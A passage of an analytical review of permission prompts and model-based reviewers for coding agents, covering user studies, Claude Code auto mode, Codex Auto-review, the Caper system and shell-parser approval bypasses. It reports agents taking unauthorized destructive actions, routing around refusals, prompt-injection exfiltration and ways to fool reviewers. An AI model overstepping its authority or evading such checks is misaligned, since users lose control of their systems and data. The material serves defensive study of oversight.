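Surveys cover people who work on real projects, but rely on what those people report. In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review, and 130 (64%) said they often did so for at least one type. The share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet, external services or connected tools (36%).

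Careful code reviewers did this almost as often as other developers (61% against 67%). However, developers who inspected diffs were more likely to look closely before approving four sensitive types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production configuration. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, though these developers may simply be more interested in details.

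Oddly, developers who knew the risks were more likely to skip close review. Among those aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% (103 of 147) often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% (20 of 46) of those who reported no such awareness. The association remained after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents and how the researchers had recruited them.

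The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless. The carelessness may have come first, or some unmeasured feature of a developer's work could produce both. Experienced users may also rely less on the prompt because they watch the agent's output and interrupt it when needed, as 57% of respondents said they did. A quick approval isn't always a fault, since a familiar, low-risk command may not need a close look. The survey also had no questions about allowlists, which determine how many prompts a developer sees.

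In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Among those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose several answers, and many people probably do all three at different times. When a request involves writing, deleting or higher privileges, 76.6% said they check it more carefully, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected.

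This suggests that people decide how closely to read a request by how dangerous it looks. That is sensible as long as dangerous requests look dangerous, but it fails when a routine-looking command does something else, or when the reader has stopped noticing the words that should alarm them. Salerno and colleagues recruited participants through their own contacts and online communities. People also tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the 47.7% is better read as an upper estimate for this group than as a measure of what people do at the prompt.

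### Why rules written in advance gave weaker protection

People might make better decisions about what an agent may do if they decide before a task instead of in the middle of it. Yan (2026) tested this idea in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people without professional software backgrounds. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email, travel and purchases. Eleven actions served the tasks the participant had been given, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

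One group of 34 participants approved or refused every action. In a second group of 44, a model allowed eight actions and passed ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. The remaining 35 first set four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The prompts described each action in the same plain language for everyone.

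People who decided action by action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, while those who wrote rules blocked about 40%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rule writers also did 14.5 points worse than the group with the model, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

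Part of the explanation is that most of the rules left the decision to the participant. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The 35 rule writers faced 245 overreach actions between them. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 run. The "ask" rules sent the other 199 back to the participants, who approved 133, bringing the total that ran to 148.

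That explains why the rules added little protection, but not why the result was worse than having no rules. The rule writers approved 67% of their 199 prompts, while the action-by-action group approved 40% of theirs. If the rule writers had also approved 40%, about 39% of all their overreach actions would have run, almost the same as in the other group. When the prompt was about reading private messages, 17 of 23 rule writers said yes, compared with 12 of 34 in the action-by-action group. Writing rules may have made participants feel that they had already dealt with the risky cases, but this is a guess because Yan didn't collect people's reasons.

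Participants' reluctance to commit was clearest in their rules for private information. Both actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without hindering the assigned tasks, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and ten chose "never". Keeping the choice open was reasonable at the time, since they couldn't know what requests would come. They later approved 24 of 56 overreach actions that they had said, before the simulated day began, the assistant should never take.

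The overreach in this study wasn't always harmful. All 31 rule writers who received a prompt about phoning the airport to confirm the flight agreed to it, and many may have been glad of the help. Nobody's real money or messages were at stake. Yan assigned some late recruits only to the rule-writing group, which weakens the randomization. The gap was 25.0 points in the initial randomized sample, but that sample included only 16 rule writers.

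An "ask" rule guarantees only that a prompt appears, so an auditor who records it as a block will overstate the protection. The participants' own impressions don't help measure that protection, because all three groups reported feeling similarly in control.

### Fatigue

The usual explanation for careless approval is fatigue, in which repeated prompts use up people's attention and they begin to answer by habit. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats attention as a budget. A reviewer who receives five requests can read each one, but by the three-hundredth routine request is primed to approve a malicious one. On this view, even a correctly answered prompt about a harmless action uses attention that the reviewer will need for a dangerous one.

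The practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues describe much the same thing. One complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and another stopped caring after a series of similar requests. Deadlines made it worse. In the survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and the researchers think the true share is higher. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment also fits this account.

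In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in code review among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents on GitHub over seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% per review from the first tenth of the reviewers' experience to the last. Approval of pull requests written by humans fell over the same period in the same repositories, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

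Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but they can't rule out justified trust because they didn't measure whether the agents' code improved. Workload may also matter, because the median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which could mean longer queues. Code review is also only loosely comparable to permission prompts, since a reviewer can return to a diff the next day without holding up the agent as an unanswered prompt does.

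I think fatigue is real but can't fully explain why people approve dangerous actions. Even early in a session, more than four out of five of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command. In Yan's experiment, the rule writers received fewer prompts than the people who decided every action, an average of 10.9 against 18, but approved a larger share of the overreach they saw. Learning could also explain the decline over a session. After 50 harmless prompts, even a fully rested person has reason to expect the next one to be harmless and read it less closely.

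### Prompts that hide the effect

Even a careful user can judge only what the approval prompt shows. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, mostly from GitHub issues. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 harnesses. The researchers traced each one to one or more causes in the model, the harness or the user's review.

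User review played a part in 105 reports. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Some prompts contained long one-line scripts that few people could interpret at a glance. Others were short but just as opaque. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the file contains. Because the prompt doesn't show what that code would do, a person who approves it hasn't misjudged the action.

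The counts of 80 and 31 show that both problems occur in practice, but we can't use them to calculate rates or judge which problem is more dangerous. People post publicly when something goes wrong, 83 of the 290 reports describe a weakness without demonstrated harm, and nobody knows how many sessions ran without trouble under either condition. Zhong and colleagues think the two problems are connected, because people faced with hundreds of prompts they can't interpret turn the prompts off.

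*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on what prompts should contain. In its experiment, 80 volunteers each received 12 requests, half of them malicious. In one scenario, the user has told an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted and the file name is unremarkable, so only the file's history reveals that sending it would violate the user's instruction.

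Four groups of 20 saw different versions of the prompt. The last two versions contained the same facts, but the final one stated their combined consequence in a sentence and linked it to the events behind it.

| What the prompt displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
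| Also the user's original restriction and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organizing it brought a further gain of 7.9 points after adjustment, but the interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so organizing may have had no effect. For violations that depended on several steps in sequence, volunteers still approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the fuller prompts. The study was small, its analysis was not preregistered, and the volunteers knew their job was to review requests.

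The share of bad requests also affects how carefully people check. Half the requests in this experiment were malicious, and seven of the 18 actions in Yan's were overreach. People who see that many bad requests have more reason to keep checking than a developer who sees one in a thousand, so both experiments probably overstate how well people review requests in practice. The difference in developers' exposure to bad requests may partly explain why Yan's action-by-action group blocked 59.6% of overreach while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands.

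Hidden effects can't explain those testers' misses either, because the danger was visible in the planted command itself. A prompt can only help someone catch a dangerous action if it contains the relevant information and the person reads it. I expect people to read prompts less if doing so rarely tells them anything useful.

### What follows for design

If fatigue is the main problem, the harness should show fewer prompts and reserve them for actions with serious consequences. Wu and colleagues propose allowing low-risk actions, asking about risky ones and forbidding some altogether. But every prompt removed becomes an automatic approval or refusal, so someone has to sort the actions correctly in advance. Yan's participants mostly declined to do this with four broad categories. Yan suggests narrower rules based on users' actual decisions. For instance, after a user has approved several messages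 to one recipient, a new rule could allow further messages to that recipient if the user confirms the rule.

That confirmation step is important because, as Salerno and colleagues warn, repeated approval may reflect only tiredness or a deadline, not a preference. A harness that learned from such approvals would give the agent lasting permission for actions the user approved without paying enough attention.

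If hidden effects are the main problem, the prompt should state which files or services the action will touch, what will change and whether the user can undo it. Wu and colleagues list the claim that such previews lead to better decisions as an open hypothesis, and the experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives it some early support. But the fullest prompts took about twice as long to answer as the plainest. At the median times in the table, answering a hundred prompts a day would take roughly 55 minutes with the fullest prompts and 27 with the plainest. Participants also found the fuller prompts considerably more demanding. Adding detail to every prompt could therefore bring back the fatigue that the first remedy is meant to relieve.

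The details in a prompt also have to be correct. A fuller prompt doesn't help if it names the wrong file, and a summary of consequences can only include what the software behind it has detected. In a separate test, the monitor that Hossain and colleagues built for this purpose caught 89.2% of 120 violations, so a reviewer would not have seen about one in ten.

Salerno and colleagues want approval prompts to let people say what they mean by a refusal. A user who refuses a command may want the agent to find another way, or may not want the result at all. One practitioner told them about refusing several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new route was consistent with the refusal.

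Zhong and colleagues propose reviewing much of what an agent does after it acts. Their experimental filesystem holds the agent's changes in a staging area, where the user can inspect them before accepting or discarding them. Reading a secret can't be undone, so the filesystem prompts the user before such reads and shows the actual path, whichever command is responsible. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with the usual setup, and users had to intervene less. Users also judge real effects instead of predicting them from a command. This works only for files. An email or a change to a remote database takes effect outside the staging area, so the user still has to decide beforehand.

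## How a model decides in a person's place

Anthropic and OpenAI both let a model review an agent's actions, as an alternative to prompts that people approve by habit. Claude Code's auto mode began in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. OpenAI followed in April with Auto-review for Codex. A model reviewer doesn't tire over a long session, but it can judge an action only from what the harness passes to it.

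### Which actions reach the reviewer

Most tool calls in auto mode run without review. Claude Code first applies the user's deny and ask rules, which Anthropic says block or prompt as usual. It then allows tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and code search, and calls that match one of the user's narrow allow rules. It also allows edits inside the project folder, except to protected paths. The reviewer checks the rest, which includes most shell commands, web requests, calls to external tools and file operations outside the project.

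Auto mode suspends allow rules such as interpreter wildcards because they would approve a call before it reached the reviewer. Anthropic describes its list of suspended rules as best-effort and inevitably incomplete. A rule for a company's own script launcher may permit as much as one for `python` without being on the list, so an auditor still has to read the rules that stay active.

The review has two stages. First, a fast filter reads the transcript and gives only a yes-or-no decision on whether to block the call, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the decision is yes, the model receives the same input with a different final instruction, which tells it to reason before deciding. Claude Code blocks the call only if the second decision is also yes. Most calls pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning runs only on the few that the filter flags.

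The agent can continue its task after a block. It receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path without working around the refusal. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, which limits how long a hijacked or overeager agent can keep trying variations. In the March design, an unattended run stopped at that point because there was nobody to ask. Newer versions can send actions to Anthropic's servers for review, and Anthropic says Claude Code refuses an action if the server reviews the session but returns no verdict for that action.

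### The reviewer's instructions

Anthropic wrote most of the reviewer's prompt, and users can change three parts of it: the description of the trusted environment, the list of actions to block and the list of exceptions. By default, the reviewer trusts the working folder and the remote repositories configured for it when the session started. If the agent adds another remote during the session, the reviewer treats it as external.

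More than twenty default rules describe what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, relying on untrusted code or services, and skipping review or interfering with other people's work. Narrow exceptions let the agent, for example, install packages the project already declares or push to the session's working branch. The reviewer compares an action with the block rules and then the exceptions, and finally considers whether the user authorized it.

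Since launch, Anthropic has added "hard denies", which the user's request is not supposed to override. Sending code or secrets to an outside destination is in this category. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

The reviewer is prompted to judge an action by what it would do, whatever the command looks like, and to treat chained commands as one action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer is supposed to evaluate the script's contents, which appear in the earlier tool call. This works for code the agent wrote during the session, but not for a script that was already in the repository, because the reviewer does not receive its contents.

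### What the harness withholds from the reviewer

The reviewer gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations because the agent might persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It also removes tool results, through which most hostile text enters a session. If a file contains an instruction to send the project's secrets to a web address for "validation" and the agent obeys, the reviewer sees a transfer of secrets that the user never requested, but not the text that made it seem reasonable.

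The reviewer often can't determine where a detail in a command came from. When a user at Anthropic asked an agent to "cancel my job", the agent searched the computing cluster and chose the job with the closest name. A reviewer that sees only the command can't determine whether the job's identifier came from a reliable lookup or a guess, or who owns the job. Anthropic accepted this limitation to get better protection against prompt injection.

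It also tested showing the reviewer more or less of the transcript. Including the agent's messages and tool results made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript gives the agent's framing more influence. Showing only tool calls produced the lowest miss rate, but the reviewer then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Withholding hostile text from the reviewer doesn't protect the agent, which still has to read web pages and files. A separate detector therefore scans tool results and adds a warning when it finds what looks like an injection. To succeed, an attack has to redirect the agent despite any warning and produce a call that the reviewer classifies as harmless and consistent with the user's request.

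By August 2026 Anthropic had given the reviewer some of the missing context in a more controlled form. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the reviewer receives the repository's git status. Before a push, Claude Code checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. These facts help the reviewer judge ownership and consequences without relying on the agent's account.

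### The results at launch

In March 2026, Anthropic published results from three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and 1,000 generated attempts to leak data, many of them obfuscated.

| Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False-block rate, 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
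| Miss rate, 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Miss rate, 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release calls that the first stage flagged, so it lowers the false-block rate and raises the miss rate. On the real traffic, the first stage flagged about 850 calls and the second released all but about 40. The second stage also released about 11% of the overeager actions that the first had correctly flagged, since (0.17 − 0.066) / (1 − 0.066) ≈ 0.11. Anthropic accepted more misses to avoid interrupting roughly one call in twelve.

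A miss rate of 17% on 52 cases means about nine misses, too few for a precise estimate. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions from small samples, gives the range of underlying rates that fit such a result. With *p* = 9/52, *n* = 52 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*) ≈ 0.196 ± 0.102

The true miss rate on actions like these could therefore be from about 9% to 30%. The same calculation for the synthetic leaks gives about 4% to 7%, but that range does not show how closely synthetic leaks resemble real ones.

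Anthropic's 52 cases include only actions that somebody noticed, and the reviewer might do worse on less conspicuous ones. Anthropic also used the same cases to tune the first stage and to compare designs, which tends to make the final score higher than it would be on new cases. The false-block rate comes from the company's own staff, whose work may differ from that of other users.

A small false-block rate per call can produce a noticeable number of blocked sessions. The payroll company Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is useful. But if each reviewed call has a 0.4% chance of a false block, about 10% of sessions with 26 such calls would contain one even if the agent never tried anything dangerous (1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 0.10). An auditor has to examine the blocked actions to know whether the blocks were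 useful.

Anthropic said at the time that auto mode was a clear improvement for people who ran Claude Code without any checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully examined every action. The number of harmful actions the reviewer lets through also depends on how often the agent proposes them.

### Vague consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly counted something in the session as consent. For example, it counted "clean up the PR" as consent to the force-push. Sometimes the user had approved one similar action earlier, and the reviewer applied that approval to the new one.

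The mistake is confusing an action that serves the user's goal with one the user has authorized. Force-pushing may tidy a pull request, but someone who asks for a tidy pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to lose the branch's history. Under the reviewer's existing instructions, anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" is a question rather than an order. Anthropic tried further changes to the prompt but found none whose benefits outweighed their drawbacks.

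An observation in *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, suggests how much auto mode relies on the user's words. To record auto mode's verdicts on particular calls, the researchers instructed the agent to propose those calls. When the instruction was in the system prompt, which an agent's operator normally writes, auto mode allowed some calls and refused others. When the same instruction was in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call they presented.

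Some of this is intended, because an explicit request is the clearest form of consent. But the text in the user's message doesn't always come from the user. A scheduled job might build the message from an issue report or an email, and the reviewer could then mistake a stranger's request for the user's authorization. An auditor should find out who and what can write to the user's message.

### Ambiguous requests in AmPermBench

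In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests that leave their exact scope unclear. The requests are to delete old git branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Their wording ranges from explicit commands to hints, and their targets from one named item to a broad set. Half concern development systems and half concern production.

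Each request authorizes the agent to change only the items on a fixed list. If a user asks to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", the list contains that user's jobs for that ticket in the queue the user named. The agent must not cancel a colleague's job with a similar name.

In April 2026 the researchers ran these requests in auto mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, 142 of them outside what the user had authorized. Auto mode blocked 27 of the unauthorized actions and allowed 115, a miss rate of 81% (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorized actions.

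In 51 of the 115 misses, the agent edited a file inside the project folder, which a default setting allowed without review. That default was too broad for the task. The reviewer wrongly allowed the other 64 actions, which were 70% of the 91 unauthorized actions it examined.

The edits happened partly because the benchmark kept its simulated jobs and stored objects in project files such as `jobs.json`. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited the file instead. On a real cluster, removing a line from such a file might not cancel anything. But many teams control servers and data pipelines through files in a repository, where an automated system may act on an edit before anyone reviews it. One of the four tasks, removing stored files, accounts for 78 of the 115 misses. Without it, the miss rate would be 64% (37 of 58).

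The reviewer seemed to respond to how risky a command looked. It was less likely to flag a precise command aimed at one wrong item than a command that named many items, although the mix of tasks explains some of this difference. Its miss rate was lower for production systems than for development systems (75% versus 88%), but its false-block rate was higher (35% versus 9%). These results fit a reviewer that can recognize a dangerous kind of command but lacks information about which jobs belong to the user.

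More explicit requests didn't clearly lower the miss rate. It was 81% for the most explicit wording, 88% for the vaguest, and lowest for wording in between. The agent could resolve the ambiguity by asking the user, but Anthropic says auto mode nudges Claude to keep working rather than ask clarifying questions.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%, because their tests deliberately placed authorized and unauthorized items side by side. They tested one agent model in simulated environments and ran each request once. Another model judged the actions, and a human who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. The result applies best to teams that give an agent loosely worded maintenance work on shared systems. Auto mode was barely better than bypass mode overall, with the agent safely completing 32.8% of the test tasks compared with 29.7%.

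### The tests behind the new default

Anthropic published several new comparisons when it announced auto mode as the default in August 2026. In the experiment with paid testers, the reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, while the testers blocked 143. The reviewer's block rate stayed level as sessions grew longer.

Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the reviewer allowed. It follows that 137 commands were caught by both and 110 by neither. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands that got past the reviewer were probably harder for people to recognize too. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer alone. Anthropic gives no false-block rate for this experiment, and a reviewer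 that blocked everything would have caught 100% of these commands.

Another comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to let their data be used. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

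This supports the default but doesn't prove that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own modes at the time, and those who chose auto mode may have had different projects or habits. The percentages also depend on which sessions Anthropic flagged. If its systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share with serious harm would be lower even if auto mode was no safer. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions in either group.

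Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the reviewer mainly by giving it more context about the repository and the data. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic hadn't seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

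Across all of Apollo's attacks, including those Anthropic had studied while making its changes, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the miss rate on the unseen attacks also began at 12%, the two changes would bring it to about 7.8% (0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02), so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on familiar attacks. Anthropic cautions that the 7% applies to deliberately adversarial cases, not ordinary use.

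### Prompt injection tests

Anthropic commissioned a further test from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review was 5.83%.

The test shows more about the models than about Claude Code's reviewer. In bypass mode, which has no reviewer, attacks against the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. That would be two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the reviewer had almost nothing to catch. In Codex, the success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a much larger drop. However, full access also removes the sandbox, so the reviewer may not account for the whole drop.

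The comparison between the two products also has limits. Trajectory Labs supplied the same browser tools to both and left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. It used Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions on July 17, but OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The attackers had optimized their scenarios against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, so the choice of target doesn't obviously favour Anthropic. Ten runs of the same scenario are less informative than ten different scenarios, and a new kind of attack could still succeed.

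The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that he would like more independent confirmation of the result, and suggested trying an attack that uses a malicious third-party package. In July 2026, researchers at the AI Now Institute reported that content in a repository could mislead the reviewers in both Claude Code and Codex, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*.

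### Changes since August

On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would expand beyond Claude Code and become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators are to receive an email before it becomes the default for their organizations. Anthropic notes that the August results apply only to Claude Code, so they don't establish how well a reviewer judges an email or a calendar change in another app.

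The reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March, but Anthropic now lists Sonnet 5 as the default for the review requests that Claude Code sends itself. From version 2.1.302, users can choose a different model. An auditor who relies on a published miss rate therefore has to check which reviewer, rules and version produced it. Claude Code can write the name of the reviewing model to a debug log. Even with the newer reviewer, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

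### How Codex Auto-review differs

OpenAI's reviewer has a narrower job because the Codex sandbox already confines most commands. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the feature changes who answers approval requests but not which actions need approval. When the agent asks to run a command or edit files outside the sandbox, or to reach a blocked network address, a second Codex agent decides instead of the user. It does not review commands that run inside the sandbox, even one that deletes the project's source code.

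The reviewer sees more of the conversation than its counterpart in Claude Code. It receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. With this information, it could establish that a job number came from a list of the user's own jobs. But it can also be exposed to hostile text and the agent's justifications, the risk Anthropic chose to avoid in Claude Code.

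If a user allows every command that begins with `python`, the Codex reviewer doesn't check any of them. OpenAI advises users to allow precise commands instead, such as the one that runs a project's tests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of users in OpenAI's internal traffic had allowed all Python commands. One configuration file contained a standing permission to start another Codex session with its protections turned off.

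Both products respond similarly to repeated refusals. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in the same turn. The user can also approve one retry of a refused action. This approval covers only that exact action, and the reviewer still checks the retry and can refuse it again if the policy doesn't allow users to override that kind of block.

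Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on requests that users had approved during OpenAI's internal use in March 2026, and it approved 99.1% of them. If the users were right to approve all of these requests, the false-block rate was 0.9%. Some users may have approved requests without reading them, so a few of the reviewer's refusals could have been correct.

The researchers used synthetic tests for dangerous actions. The reviewer, which ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, rejected 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injection attacks that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate for prompt injection falls to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering, though the researchers often agreed with the reviewer that these additional cases weren't serious enough to block. The reviewer scored 96.1% on another test, MonitoringBench, but rejecting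 any action in a sequence counted as a success, so it would get credit even if it acted after the harmful step.

OpenAI's 9.7% miss rate on overeager actions is hard to compare with Anthropic's 17%, because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones. OpenAI also doesn't say how many cases it tested. In red-teaming, OpenAI found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and the researchers warn that Auto-review offers little protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make its request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

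In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents, including Codex, in May and June 2026 and criticized their model reviewers for offering little transparency or user control. That criticism applies less to the written rules. Claude Code can print its default rules, OpenAI publishes its default policy in the Codex repository, and users of both products can make changes. But nobody can tell from the rules alone whether the reviewer will allow a particular command, because a model interprets them each time. An auditor therefore needs to test the reviewer's decisions as well as read its policy.

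### Showing the reviewer what a command did

Reviewers that judge only text have trouble with commands whose effects depend on other files. For example, an agent asked to remove build artifacts and recompile might propose `make clean && make`. In one project, the cleaning step deletes a folder of temporary files, while in another it deletes the source code and the git history. The command is the same in both projects, and the reviewer may never have seen the Makefile that defines the cleaning step.

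In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose running the command before deciding whether to allow it. Their system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's container, cuts off the network and runs the command while recording what it does. It reduces the recording to a short report of changed files, attempted connections, reads of protected data such as credentials, and output. A model reviewer then compares these effects with the user's request. If the reviewer allows the command, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If it refuses, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

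The researchers tested this on 102 dangerous tasks in which an ordinary request leads the agent to run a program that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. They gave the same reviewer model different amounts of information:

| What the reviewer received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 71.6% | n/a |
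| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without evidence of the effects, the reviewer prevented much of the harm, but only by refusing most of the harmless versions as well. Predicted effects reduced the harm further but not the false blocks, because they left the reviewer uncertain. Observed effects let it tell the harmful and harmless versions apart. In one task, a database migration also dropped three tables, and the report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB. The reviewer refused the action, and the agent then made a backup and ran only the migration.

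Wu, Chen and colleagues also tested Claude Code's auto mode, with substitute models as both agent and reviewer, and 62.7% of the same tasks ended in harm. When they replaced auto mode's reviewer with Caper inside Claude Code and kept the same models, the figure fell to 6.9%. Anthropic designed auto mode's prompt for Claude, so the 62.7% doesn't measure the product customers use. But the comparison suggests that the information available to the reviewer made a large difference.

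The researchers built these tasks so that the harm was always hidden inside a program, which suits a system that watches programs run. The gain was smaller on SABER, an existing benchmark with a wider range of harms. In Claude Code, harmful outcomes fell from 14.8% with auto mode to 10.0% with Caper, and the 95% intervals overlapped slightly (12.2% to 18.0% and 7.8% to 12.7%). These figures use SABER's scoring after the researchers corrected what they considered false alarms, but Caper also did better than auto mode under the original scoring.

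The typical decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the snapshot and recording added about half a second to an allowed command. A program could still defeat Caper by detecting the sandbox or delaying its harmful action. Caper also examines only shell commands and can't reverse anything that leaves the container. If a command is meant to send a message or change a remote database, Caper can record the attempt with the network turned off, but the reviewer must decide without seeing the result.

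## How an action runs without the approval it needed

Caper's reports show that the text of a command can differ greatly from what the command does, and approval bypasses arise from this difference. The harness checks a description of the action, such as a line of shell text, a file name or a label like "read-only". Its decision is valid for that description, but the action that takes effect is a different one, which nobody has decided whether to allow.

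Let *x* be the description the harness checks, *s* the state of the machine when the action runs, and E(*x*, *s*) the resulting effect. If P(*e*) is the decision the policy requires for an effect *e*, a bypass is a case where

d(*x*, context) = allow, but P(E(*x*, *s*)) ∈ {ask, deny}

A person's approval can fail in the same way if they agreed to *x* but the policy required their decision on E(*x*, *s*). In most of the cases below, an attacker uses prompt injection to make the agent propose the action, but the same request made by mistake would also get through.

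Vendors' advisories and CVE records are the best evidence on causes and fixes. CVE is the public register of software flaws, and many of its entries carry a severity score from 0 to 10. The score reflects how much damage a flaw could do, so an auditor can't use it to judge how often the flaw has been exploited.

### A filter reads a command differently from the shell

A harness that approves commands on a list has to work out which programs a line of text will start. It uses its own parser, and the shell later reads the same line with a different one. If the two parsers interpret the line differently, the harness can approve one command while the shell runs two.

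Roo Code, an agent that works inside a code editor, lets users list commands to run automatically and commands to refuse. Lutra Security's *Roo-Code 3.54.0 Auto-Approve Bypass via Shell Command Pipe Operator* (2026), which reproduces the record for CVE-2026-82536, reports that Roo Code's parser didn't recognize one of the operators that the bash shell uses to join commands. When that operator joined an allowed command and a denied one, the parser treated them as a single allowed command, and bash ran both. Lutra Security's *Roo-Code 3.54.0 Auto-Approve Bypass via Shell Parser Word-Boundary Mismatch* (2026) covers a second record from the same day, September 8, 2026. It reports that Roo Code's parser and bash had different rules for where a comment starts, so bash could run a denied command that the check had missed.

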